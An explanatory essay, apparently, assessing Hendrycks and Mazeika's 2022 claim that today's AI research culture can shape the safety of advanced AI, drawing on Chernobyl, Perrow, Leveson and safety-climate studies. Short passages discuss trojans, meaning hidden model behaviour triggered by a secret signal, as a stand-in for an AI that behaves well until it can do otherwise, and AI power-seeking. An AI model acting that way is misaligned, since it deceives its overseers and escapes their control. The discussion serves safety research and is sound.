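# Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument that today's research culture shapes how advanced AI will be made safe

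## Accident research and safety culture before 2022

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika, of the University of Illinois, argued that researchers can make advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence) safer before it exists by improving their field's safety culture, setting precedents and building safety in early. They claimed that today's research can influence how safe advanced AI will be, not that today's norms will largely decide it.

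Hendrycks and Mazeika draw much of their reasoning from engineers and social scientists who study accidents in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. These scholars disagree, particularly about how far good attitudes can protect an organisation that runs a dangerous technology.

### Root causes and systems

The older way to explain an accident is as a chain of events. An investigator starts with the loss and works backwards from each event to its cause, until reaching a "root cause" such as a cracked part or an operator who skipped a step. On this model, removing the root cause would have prevented the accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that such models capture only linear causality, whereas modern systems are full of feedback loops, multiple causes and self-reinforcing processes. Where the investigator stops is also partly a choice, since one can nearly always ask why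 the operator skipped the step. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) summarised the engineering literature for an AI audience, including a warning that investigators who look for causal chains tend to settle on technical faults and operator errors and miss the conditions behind them.

The warning comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and others, including Jens Rasmussen and Erik Hollnagel, proposed studying the whole sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people and organisations that build and run it and the rules and pressures they work under. They see safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and not to any of its parts. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a valve in a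 nuclear power plant. An engineer can measure how reliably the valve works, but whether it is safe depends on what surrounds it.

They also describe an accident in which every part worked as designed. When the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, extended its legs during descent, the legs produced spurious signals, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The designers had not considered how the legs and the engine software would interact, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

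Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers and managers identify constraints that the system must never violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Each level of the system, from legislature to regulator to company to operator, enforces its share of the constraints and reports to the level above. Accidents happen when this enforcement is inadequate. A weak safety team or pressure to meet a deadline is then a contributing factor, which makes accidents more likely without directly causing any one of them.

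### Chernobyl, explained twice

On 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a test on a turbine generator, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor. The reactor's design allowed its power to rise when more of the cooling water turned to steam, and the extra power produced still more steam. The control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their ends. As a fully raised rod moved down, it first pushed water out of the lower part of the core, which increased the reaction there before the rod began to suppress it.

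Described as a chain of events, the Chernobyl accident began when the operators disabled the emergency cooling system, let the power drop too low, blocked an automatic shutdown and withdrew too many control rods. When they started the test, the pumps slowed, more water boiled and the power surged. In this view, the root cause was the operators' disregard for the rules. Soviet experts gave roughly this account at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, the Soviet academician Valeriy Legasov held that only flagrant violations could have turned the reactor's drawbacks into a disaster. The Soviet side did admit to the drawbacks, and the Los Angeles Times headlined its story that month *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But an analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the same newspaper that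 the accident "certainly was human error".

In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety reviewed the evidence again and withdrew several of the charges against the reactor's staff. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at low power. The chief engineer had authorised them to disable the emergency cooling, and the normal procedures required them to block the shutdown signal at that power level. They had indeed withdrawn too many rods, but they thought the limit on rods was meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know how strongly the number of rods left in the core affected the reactor's stability. The equipment that calculated that number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

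The group also examined failures outside the control room. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the defect in the rods in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and said he would correct it, but made no changes. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type had already pointed to major weaknesses, but the operators at Chernobyl had never learned its cause. Soviet authorities had approved the design although it did not meet many of their own requirements, and the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.

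The second account mostly adds places where somebody could have intervened. If the operators caused the accident, the remedy is better operators. But the measures that Soviet engineers reported afterward were changes to the reactor and its controls: more absorbers in the core, a faster shutdown system, a display of the rod margin in the control room, and a two-key lock on the bypass of the emergency protection. The advisory group asked whether it mattered which weakness had set off the explosion, since any of several could have.

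The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because the group changed its mind partly in response to new facts, above all about the rods. A careful investigator tracing a chain of events could have used those facts too. Anatoly Dyatlov, formerly the plant's deputy chief engineer, reached such a conclusion in a reply published in NEI Magazine, where he blamed only the reactor's designers. That moves the root cause up a level but keeps the same form of explanation. The group did not go that far, and still held that the operators had shown very poor judgement by changing the test on the spot while the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for.

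### What "safety culture" means

The same advisory group brought the term "safety culture" into use in its first report on Chernobyl in 1986, though James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, dates the idea to 1980. The term caught on before it had an agreed meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It described safety culture as the traits and attitudes of organisations and their people that ensure safety at nuclear plants comes before everything else and each safety issue gets "the attention warranted by" its importance. The agency later widened the wording to cover "protection and safety" in general, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records.

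The definition covers both the framework that managers provide and how staff respond to it. The group considered good procedures insufficient if people follow them mechanically. It expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination, including a set for research organisations. It also held that a plant's safety depends partly on the wider science and engineering community. When Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the concept to a research field, they are therefore extending an idea that was present only in outline in 1991.

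By 1992 the group had concluded that the Chernobyl accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including the bodies that designed and regulated the reactors. The group had detailed evidence about the designers and regulators, but for the other power plants it relied partly on the assumption that practices at Chernobyl were typical.

Reason, a psychologist, complained that the IAEA's definition of safety culture sets out an ideal without the means to achieve it. Social scientists disagree about whether culture is something an organisation has, which managers can change, or something an organisation is, which emerges from the beliefs of all its members. Reason favoured the first view, arguing that collective practices are much easier to change than collective values. One of his examples is an American scheme in which pilots report their own mistakes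 to NASA. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the outset to more than 2,000. The rule changed what pilots did, though these figures do not show whether accidents fell. The opposing view now also appears in work on AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) contains the objection that "culture is not an operating system", so nobody can install its elements and expect a predictable reduction in risk.

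Hendrycks and Mazeika define safety culture more narrowly than the IAEA does, as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety. They list the resources of safety teams, the incentives in the field and the quality of leadership as separate contributing factors. They quote a judgement from Leveson's presentation at a 2020 workshop that safety culture is the factor "most important to fix" for anyone who hopes to avoid further accidents. Few people would dispute the importance of culture if it includes management structures and resources, as it does for the IAEA, but it is a much bolder claim that attitudes alone matter most.

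### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted all such remedies. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on it: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow pointed to two properties of such systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone has time to stop it. When a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

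Backup components do not solve the problem, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at the joint that failed in 1986. NASA's managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first failed, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too.

From the mid-1980s, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Management theory at the time assumed that organisations learn by trial and error. Roberts's account in *Organizing for Reliability* describes groups that could not learn this way, because "the first error was the last trial", yet worked almost without error. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers,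 and the group also studied air traffic control and power grid management. The researchers found that these organisations gave safety a high priority, paid close attention to small problems, had deep technical expertise and readily let the people nearest to the danger decide. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman may abort a landing. The researchers inferred that organisations can avoid system accidents by creating the right behaviour and attitudes.

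Leveson and colleagues rejected both positions in 2009. They argued that Perrow's sorting of whole industries by complexity and coupling predicts accidents badly. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous category, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing much lower, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have high accident rates. In their view, he was wrong to treat complexity and coupling as facts about an industry, because engineers choose them for each design. Engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling without adding any backup. These are strong objections, although the example of nuclear weapons is weaker than the others. Leveson and colleagues concede that Scott Sagan's collection of near-misses with such weapons could be read as a record of good luck as easily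 as of good defences.

Leveson and colleagues argued that the Berkeley group had selected organisations for their good safety records and then credited those records to the practices it found there. Other factors could also explain the records. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample space between aircraft. The seaman on the carrier can only make the operation safer, whereas a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may cross another aircraft's path. The researchers also visited the carriers in peacetime, when the navy lost little by cancelling flights in bad weather. Most organisations have to balance safety against some other purpose, and their staff notice which comes first. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline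 for the International Space Station.

Leveson and colleagues found one clear case of an organisation that puts safety above everything else, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which prevents submarines from flooding. In 45 years, the navy had lost no submarine in the programme to hull failure. The programme has a single narrow aim, and the navy has no competitors who might put it out of business.

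These positions differ widely on how much culture can do to prevent accidents. If Perrow is right, careful people can reduce the number of small failures but cannot foresee every combination of them, so the most dangerous systems will still fail. The Berkeley group's findings suggest that culture can achieve a great deal, though La Porte was guarded and subtitled a 1996 article on these organisations "Unlikely, Demanding, and At Risk". Leveson takes a position between the two. She regards shared values as one form of control among several, alongside rules, procedures and technical design, and thinks managers can change a culture by changing the conditions in which people work.

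Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Perrow, La Porte and Leveson, and are closest to Leveson. They cite Perrow and La Porte together for the point that safety involves more than fixing failure modes directly, which both would accept. But they stretch Perrow too far when they list his book among the sources for the claim that concepts from risk analysis have allowed complex, high-risk systems to operate "without catastrophes". He argued that some of these systems will have catastrophes regardless.

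Aircraft carriers are a poor guide to AI by the tests of Leveson and colleagues. La Porte described the organisations he studied as having nearly full technical knowledge of their operations and relatively stable processes. AI companies compete on new technology, and Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warn that AI systems can develop capabilities their designers did not anticipate. AI developers therefore cannot simply copy the habits of carrier crews, and would have to work out which controls suit their own hazards.

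## The argument Hendrycks and Mazeika made in 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for researchers who run experiments on machine-learning systems and want to reduce existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. These researchers cannot test safety measures on advanced AI (or "strong AI", as Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly call it) before anyone has built it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that researchers can still influence it without knowing the future in detail, just as people save for retirement decades ahead and raise their children in safe surroundings, and communities improve their norms.

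### The steps of the argument

The authors spread their reasoning over a discussion of risk analysis and a list of long-term strategies. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Safety depends on many contributing factors, such as safety culture and the cost of safety features, so research that improves one of them can help even if it fixes no particular fault.
2. Research can change these factors. Good work "can influence our field's understanding and set precedents", which later researchers or companies then follow. A dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) turns a vague worry into a task with a score, and so attracts other researchers. In time, safety concerns "can become normalized".
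3. Early choices tend to last. One version of the paper contains the sentence "working on safety early can have founder effects", a term from genetics for the lasting influence of a small founding population. The authors' evidence is the insecurity of the early Internet and an estimate that most safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.
4. The people who direct the development of advanced AI will weigh the costs and benefits of each safety feature. Researchers can make these features cheaper and more effective now, so that later decision-makers include more of them.
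5. A crisis forces people to decide quickly, and they use what is available. The authors quote the economist Milton Friedman: "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around".

Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that researchers can "help shape the processes that will eventually lead to strong AI systems". This is a much weaker claim than "largely determine". To defend the stronger claim, they would have to show that norms outweigh law, competition, money and the technical difficulty of the problem. They do not try to show this, and they list competition and regulation as separate contributing factors.

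Two of their phrases go further. They call effects on the field's understanding and norms "integral to any successful effort toward risk reduction", which makes such effects necessary for success but doesn't mean they decide the outcome. They also write that research can "reliably" help to improve long-term outcomes. This leaves open how much it can help, but it is still a bold claim about a technology that does not yet exist.

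The argument also does not depend entirely on norms. A cheap safety feature may appeal to a company whose staff have never thought much about safety, and a legislator in a crisis can adopt a method that most researchers had ignored. Today's research could still affect safety in these two ways if the founder effects turned out to be weak.

### From researchers to the builders of advanced AI

A research norm, meaning a practice that researchers expect of one another, makes advanced AI safer only if the people who build advanced AI follow it. Hendrycks and Mazeika say little about how this would happen. They refer to "future decision-makers" without explaining who these people will be or why they would share the habits of today's researchers.

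Hendrycks gave an answer the same year in a companion post with Thomas Woodside, later his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They expected experiments on the most advanced systems to become so expensive that a very small number of people would set research directions. Nobody could know who these people would be, but they might include any number of the top AI researchers of 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside believed that most of those researchers had little sympathy for safety work, so they wanted to win more of them over, including in China, and to train safety-minded people to become top researchers themselves.

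They did not think money would be enough. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), still held academic posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and a third, Yoshua Bengio, had stayed in academia entirely. Hendrycks and Woodside inferred that such people choose problems largely out of interest and pay little attention to complaints from people who have contributed little to the field.

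This fills the gap in the paper but changes the argument. If a handful of people will set the direction, the attitudes of others in the field matter mainly through their effect on that handful. The people who set research directions may also have little say over release dates or the safety budget, which executives and investors can control.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggested another route, through the habits a company starts with. AI developers with weak organisational safety, they wrote, might inherit their norms from academia ("publish or perish") or from startups ("move fast and break things"), and such norms are hard to change once established. This supports the idea that companies adopt norms from their field and keep them. But the examples are of bad norms, and the mechanism doesn't make companies any more likely to adopt good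 ones.

Hendrycks and Woodside thought it unrealistic to make safety a norm straight away. Many machine-learning researchers rolled their eyes at the subject, which the two took as a sign of a deficient safety culture. Researchers would first have to accept the arguments about risk. They would also need clear, concrete tasks that they could take on without much risk, metrics to define success, and funding, workshops and prizes. A community could start to expect safety work of its members only after that. Some tasks would improve the culture more than others. Building very reliable systems, for instance, trains people to think about rare failures in a way that improving average accuracy does not.

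In a comment published in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said that over a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety problems, and that the field should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. He wanted to propose problems that would gradually build support. He and Woodside recognised that as the field grows, people who join because a problem interests them may drift away from its original purpose. They wanted researchers and funders who care about existential risk to keep the field focused on that purpose.

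Hendrycks and Mazeika had no experiment to support this account, and admitted that nobody could run one. Testing how safety culture affects existential risk would require comparing many outcomes, but nobody could observe further outcomes after an existential catastrophe. They relied instead on factors that had proved useful in similar settings, so their argument is only as strong as the comparison with other industries.

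### Two examples

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their running example. An anomaly detector spots inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before, and can alert a person or switch the system to a cautious fallback. Better detectors improve several contributing factors, such as how soon operators notice trouble and how likely they are to tire of alarms and ignore them. Researchers can also measure progress on anomaly detection, which makes it a practical way into safety work, and Hendrycks and Mazeika think this improves the field's culture.

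Anomaly detection also illustrates the later steps of the argument. Researchers began working on it for deep learning several years before 2022, and Hendrycks and Mazeika credit this early start with making the techniques more mature. One such technique is Outlier Exposure, which they introduced with a colleague in 2019. They found that training a detector on many real examples of unusual data made it better at recognising kinds of anomaly absent from its training data. The technique is simple and requires little extra computation, so developers have little reason to leave it out. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that, in a crisis, detectors could be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require them.

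The early part of this account is much better supported than the rest, because researchers did build and improve the detectors. The techniques would plausibly have been less mature without an early start, but Hendrycks and Mazeika have no comparison to prove it, and in 2022 the use of detectors in regulation was only a possibility.

Their second example, which went less smoothly, comes from one of their X-Risk Sheets, a 15-item questionnaire on which researchers assess how their own work affects existential risk. Eight items concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six compare its effects on safety and on general capabilities, and the last provides space for doubts. Researchers answer some items in writing and tick boxes for others, mostly to flag possible weaknesses, such as results that rest on strong theoretical assumptions. According to the instructions, no single answer decides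 whether work is relevant to existential risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, including one on adversarial training. This method protects a neural network against attackers who alter its input, such as by changing an image slightly to make the network misclassify it. During training, an algorithm searches for the alteration that most increases the network's error within a fixed limit, and the network learns to give the right answer despite it. Later researchers adopted the method as a common baseline. On the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture among the factors the work improves, and explain this as "field-building through creating a metric".

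They also tick the box for methods that trade off strongly against capabilities or economic utility. Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, costs considerably more and is harder to implement, which they say is why most real-world image classification does not use it. They hope that cheaper versions will eventually be worth using for their safety benefits. But in their guidance for this item, they write that high sensitivity to competitive pressure is evidence that a method is not viable "without firm regulations to require it".

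This case shows that a practice can become standard among researchers while most companies ignore it, which is the weak link described earlier. The metric brought people into the field and gave them a shared standard, but it did not make the method worthwhile for companies. Anomaly detection is more likely to be adopted, largely because it takes so few resources.

### The norm they proposed themselves

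Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to establish a norm that safety research should avoid capabilities externalities, which are side effects that make AI systems more capable in general. Suppose a researcher improves a model's score on a safety test. If the model is otherwise no more capable, it is clearly safer, but if it has also become better at reasoning and planning, the overall effect on safety is uncertain. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but it can do more damage when it is misused or out of control.

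The proposed norm is that safety researchers should at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and preferably avoid raising general capabilities at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capabilities as bad, and expect humanity to need them eventually, but they see no shortage of people working on them.

To check compliance, a researcher would measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves a standard indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or reward in Atari video games. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their performance at anomaly detection and found that the two tend to rise together. A method therefore makes a classifier safer than ordinary progress would only if it raises anomaly detection above what this trend predicts for the classifier's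 accuracy.

Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend line and found that even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% at anomaly detection. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input, so guessing gives 50%. This suggests that greater capability alone would not solve anomaly detection.

The norm would exclude much work that some researchers call safety research. For example, training a language model to satisfy its users tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty (reporting what one believes). They think safety researchers should work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

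Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can already study many neglected problems, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities. Writing with Woodside, Hendrycks allowed that it might one day be worth advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, if there were no other way forward. A related argument is that a team with good motives should race to build advanced AI before anyone worse does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead, and think the same resources might do more good in safety research.

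The proposed measurements capture only a method's effect on the model being tested. Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of image classifiers, so it would pass easily, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika note on its sheet that other researchers have used it to improve the general performance of language models. The sheets also depend on how strict researchers are with themselves. In a project on moral behaviour in text-based games, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues modified a popular software library to generate text more efficiently with GPT-2, an early language model. They admit on the project's sheet that this contributed to capabilities research, but leave the corresponding box empty because similar tools already existed. They may well be right that the effect was small, but many researchers could make the same excuse.

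The norm also conflicts somewhat with the aim of getting companies to adopt safety features. Companies will gladly adopt methods that make their products more capable, but the norm discourages those methods. They will tend to avoid methods that make their products less capable, as they did with adversarial training. That leaves methods that change capabilities little in either direction. Hendrycks and Woodside believed that over a dozen lines of research could meet this condition.

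### Objections and replies

If one company spends time and money on safety, a less scrupulous rival can overtake it, and the careful company's safety culture then matters very little. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Hendrycks and Woodside's post, asking who would enforce a safety culture between Google and Facebook or between China and the United States.

In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika give two replies to the objection that competitive pressure will destroy safety culture, and the two are in tension. The first is to make safety cheaper and to regulate where it stays expensive. The second appears on the sheet for a paper on power-seeking, the tendency of AI systems to acquire power to help them reach their goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that an AI system that seeks less power may be less useful, much as an employer may value unambitious staff less. They conclude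 that, under competition, a deeply ingrained safety culture "will be essential". This second reply relies on safety culture to withstand the pressure that, according to the objection, will destroy it.

By 2023 Hendrycks and Mazeika had become much more pessimistic about what culture could achieve on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues treated the race between companies and between countries as a source of risk separate from badly run organisations. They accepted that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic genuinely cared about safety, but wrote that "these values do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". They proposed safety regulation that holds all developers to a common standard, international agreements with verification, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI.

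They still wanted companies to improve their safety cultures, because accidents also happen where competition is weak. Their examples include Challenger and Chernobyl. Chernobyl is a doubtful example because there was pressure for production there, but it shows that such pressure need not come from a commercial rival. They also described how the two risks make each other worse. A company in a race may save money on information security and lose control of a model, or mistake a gain in capabilities for a gain in safety.

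Much of the objection still stands. A researcher who brings careful habits to a company will have little effect if those habits lose the company business. Binding rules would change that, and someone has to work out in advance what they should require. The objection therefore weakens the advice to prepare for crises less than it weakens the hope that companies will adopt good norms voluntarily.

Another objection is that extinction allows no second try. Other industries learned much of what they know from accidents; as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall, people say that aviation regulations are "written in blood". Lessons gained in this way may not transfer to a technology whose first great failure could be the last. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that humanity's ability to cope might be zero after it lost control of an advanced AI system. They reply that one can still reduce the probability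 of such a failure, and they measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A success rate of 99% has two nines, and 99.9% has three. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. If existential catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, an additional nine would also make civilisation last ten times longer on average. It would last about 100 years with a 1% annual risk and about 1,000 years with a 0.1% risk.

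The calculation shows why a partial improvement is worth having, but not how researchers could tell that they had gained a nine without watching systems fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika address this with "microcosms", present-day problems that share important features with future ones. One is the trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a secret signal. A model with a trojan resembles, on a small scale, an advanced AI system that behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise. Researchers can try to detect trojans, fail, and try again as often as they need to.

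It is uncertain whether the lessons will carry over to advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that a major change in machine learning methods would reduce the value of earlier experiments. They expect the benefits to safety culture to survive such a change, but they offer no evidence for this. If they are right, the case for working on safety norms early is considerably stronger.

Safety work may also create false confidence and lead companies to release their systems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts at the time. In one version of the paper, they name Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, as having no safety research team. They add that the field should guard against a false sense of security in the future. This is their weakest reply, because it relies on the neglect they hope to end, and the objection becomes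 stronger as more companies take up safety research.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed the problem further, calling it "safetywashing", which means exaggerating one's commitment to safety or the effectiveness of one's safety measures. For example, a company might advertise better reasoning as better adherence to human values. Measuring safety and capabilities side by side would help expose this. It would help less with a company that does honest safety research but trusts the results too much.

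## Whether safety culture prevents accidents and early choices last

Two premises of Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument come from outside AI: that a better safety culture prevents accidents, and that early choices about a technology are hard to undo. There is at least some evidence on both from other industries, which have had accidents to count and designs to correct.

To support the first premise, Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's remark that safety culture is the factor "most important to fix". Her opinion deserves weight because she has studied accidents for decades, but a remark in a workshop talk is an expert's judgement rather than a finding. Ranking culture above design, staffing or regulation would require comparing what each contributes to safety.

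### Safety climate and injuries

Safety culture is hard to measure, so researchers usually measure safety climate, meaning what employees say in surveys about how much priority their organisation gives to safety. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), repeats an analogy that likens culture to a person's personality and climate to their mood.

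In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies from workplaces as different as steel mills, offshore oil platforms and hair salons. They calculated the average correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one. The correlation was −0.39 for the shared climate of a work group or organisation, based on 421 groups, and −0.14 for individuals' own perceptions, based on 27,639 people. Squaring these figures shows that climate statistically accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups and 2% between individuals.

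The difference makes sense because if a whole crew agrees that its managers neglect safety, they are probably reacting to something real, whereas one person's answers partly reflect temperament. Injuries to any one person are also rare and depend heavily on luck.

Employees' gloom doesn't explain the result, even though gloomy employees might both complain more about their managers and report more accidents. Christian and colleagues could check this because some studies used medical or official records. For groups, the correlation was stronger with those records (−0.42) than with accidents that employees reported themselves (−0.21), although only two studies of groups used self-reports.

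A bigger problem is that most of the 90 studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, often by asking about injuries that had already happened. Injuries may be a cause of a poor climate as well as a result of it. An employee who sees a colleague lose a finger will probably give the workplace a lower score in the next survey. This reverse causation would produce a negative correlation even if climate had no effect on injuries.

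Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, compared how well safety climate predicts injuries with how well injuries predict climate, by separating results according to which was measured first. In 11 results where a group's climate was measured before injuries were counted, the average correlation was −0.24. In 10 results where the injuries came first, it was −0.29, so injuries predicted climate only slightly better than climate predicted injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found the opposite, but it mixed results for groups with results for individuals. Results also varied so widely from one study to another that the plausible range of correlations for a new workplace included zero in both directions.

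Some of the questionnaires added to the problem by asking how dangerous the job was. Roofers may rightly call their work dangerous even if their employer does everything possible to protect them. Beus and colleagues found that such questions inflated the apparent effect of past injuries on safety climate. The studies that predicted later injuries mostly avoided these questions, so the figure of −0.24 is largely free of this distortion.

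Among the separate topics in the surveys, employees' belief that management was committed to safety predicted later injuries most consistently, with a correlation of −0.30 and a plausible range that excluded zero. The relationship was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because managers, equipment and the safety climate itself had changed in the meantime. This gives some reason to doubt that good habits in 2022 will still protect people many years later, although culture may last longer than climate, which changes more easily.

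Surveying workers before the injuries happen does not prove causation either. A factory with worn-out machines may injure people this year, which lowers its safety climate score, and injure more next year because of the same machines. The score would then predict injuries even if the climate did not cause them. Researchers could settle this by improving the culture at some workplaces, leaving others alone and comparing the results. But Key and colleagues, who strongly favour safety culture, describe research on such interventions as preliminary. They call it "reasonable to hypothesize" that fostering a good culture will lead to good outcomes.

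On this evidence, climate probably affects ordinary injuries, but moderately at best. The surveys also test something slightly different from Hendrycks and Mazeika's premise, because they measure whether employees think their organisation puts safety first, not what the employees themselves believe about safety. Beus and colleagues treat personal attitudes as something that does not belong in a measure of climate. The finding about management commitment therefore supports the IAEA's broader idea of culture, which includes what managers do, better than it supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's narrower one.

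### From injuries to disasters

Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with catastrophes, but these studies mostly count slips, cuts and broken bones. Some safety researchers believe that minor injuries warn of severe ones, because the same carelessness leads to both. This is plausible for a worker on a ladder, but much less so for an explosion or a meltdown, which usually has different causes and safeguards. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That record was accurate, but it didn't measure the condition of the well, which blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

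One comparison points weakly in the same direction. When Beus and colleagues looked only at injuries that US employers must record because of their severity, the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.08, compared with −0.26 when studies included minor injuries. The smaller figure is based on only two results, so the difference may well be due to chance, and Beus and colleagues do not claim it is real.

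Researchers cannot count disasters instead, because there are too few. Suppose that a nuclear plant with a poor culture has a disaster once in 1,000 years on average, and that a good culture halves the risk. Over ten years, 100 plants with poor cultures would average one disaster in total, and 100 with good cultures would average half of one. Researchers could not tell the two groups apart from these counts, even though halving the risk would be a great benefit.

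Studies of the nuclear industry therefore have to use substitutes for major accidents. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, studied US nuclear power. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, so any comparison of American plants has to rely on lesser events. These are closer to a meltdown than minor workplace injuries are, but researchers still have to assume that plants with the fewest lesser events are the least likely to have a major one.

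The other source of evidence is the investigation of disasters. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the IAEA's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident found that the culture of Japan's nuclear regulator had contributed to it. The regulator was not independent enough of the industry, had too few staff and too little technical expertise, and did not act decisively on credible warnings. A survey of the plant's employees would not have measured any of this. Such investigations are much more relevant to catastrophes than injury statistics are, but because they start from failures, they cannot show how many other regulators had the same faults but no disaster.

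### Why nobody can install a culture

Even if a good culture prevents disasters, people may not know how to create one. For this reason, *Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper, warns that nobody can install a culture. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot succeeds depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards.

The paper's example is appointing an official critic. To avoid groupthink, companies sometimes assign one person to argue against a plan, but experiments on teams have found that this has little effect when the others know the critic is only playing a part. Sincere critics may not do much better. Before the Challenger launch, several engineers were free to speak and warned repeatedly about the cold, but NASA launched anyway. Critics also need access to information, protection from retaliation and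 some power over the decision.

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a more promising model, used by large technology companies to keep their websites running. Managers set an error budget, which is the amount of downtime they will tolerate, in advance. If a service exceeds it, its developers have to delay new features until the service is reliable again. Senior managers can often overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. Because the company has already agreed on what will stop a launch, engineers do not have to win that argument each time.

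This works partly because downtime costs the companies money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the paper expects that pressure will have to come from outside, for example from regulators. It also accuses researchers in Hendrycks's field who worry about existential risk of ignoring the lessons of safety science, and lists a work by Hendrycks among those it says wrongly treat AI as wholly new. That is a little unfair to Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper, which draws on Perrow and Leveson at length. But the warning about culture does apply to it, because Hendrycks and Mazeika explain how research might change attitudes in their field and say much less about who would have the power to stop a dangerous project.

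### When the important decisions are made

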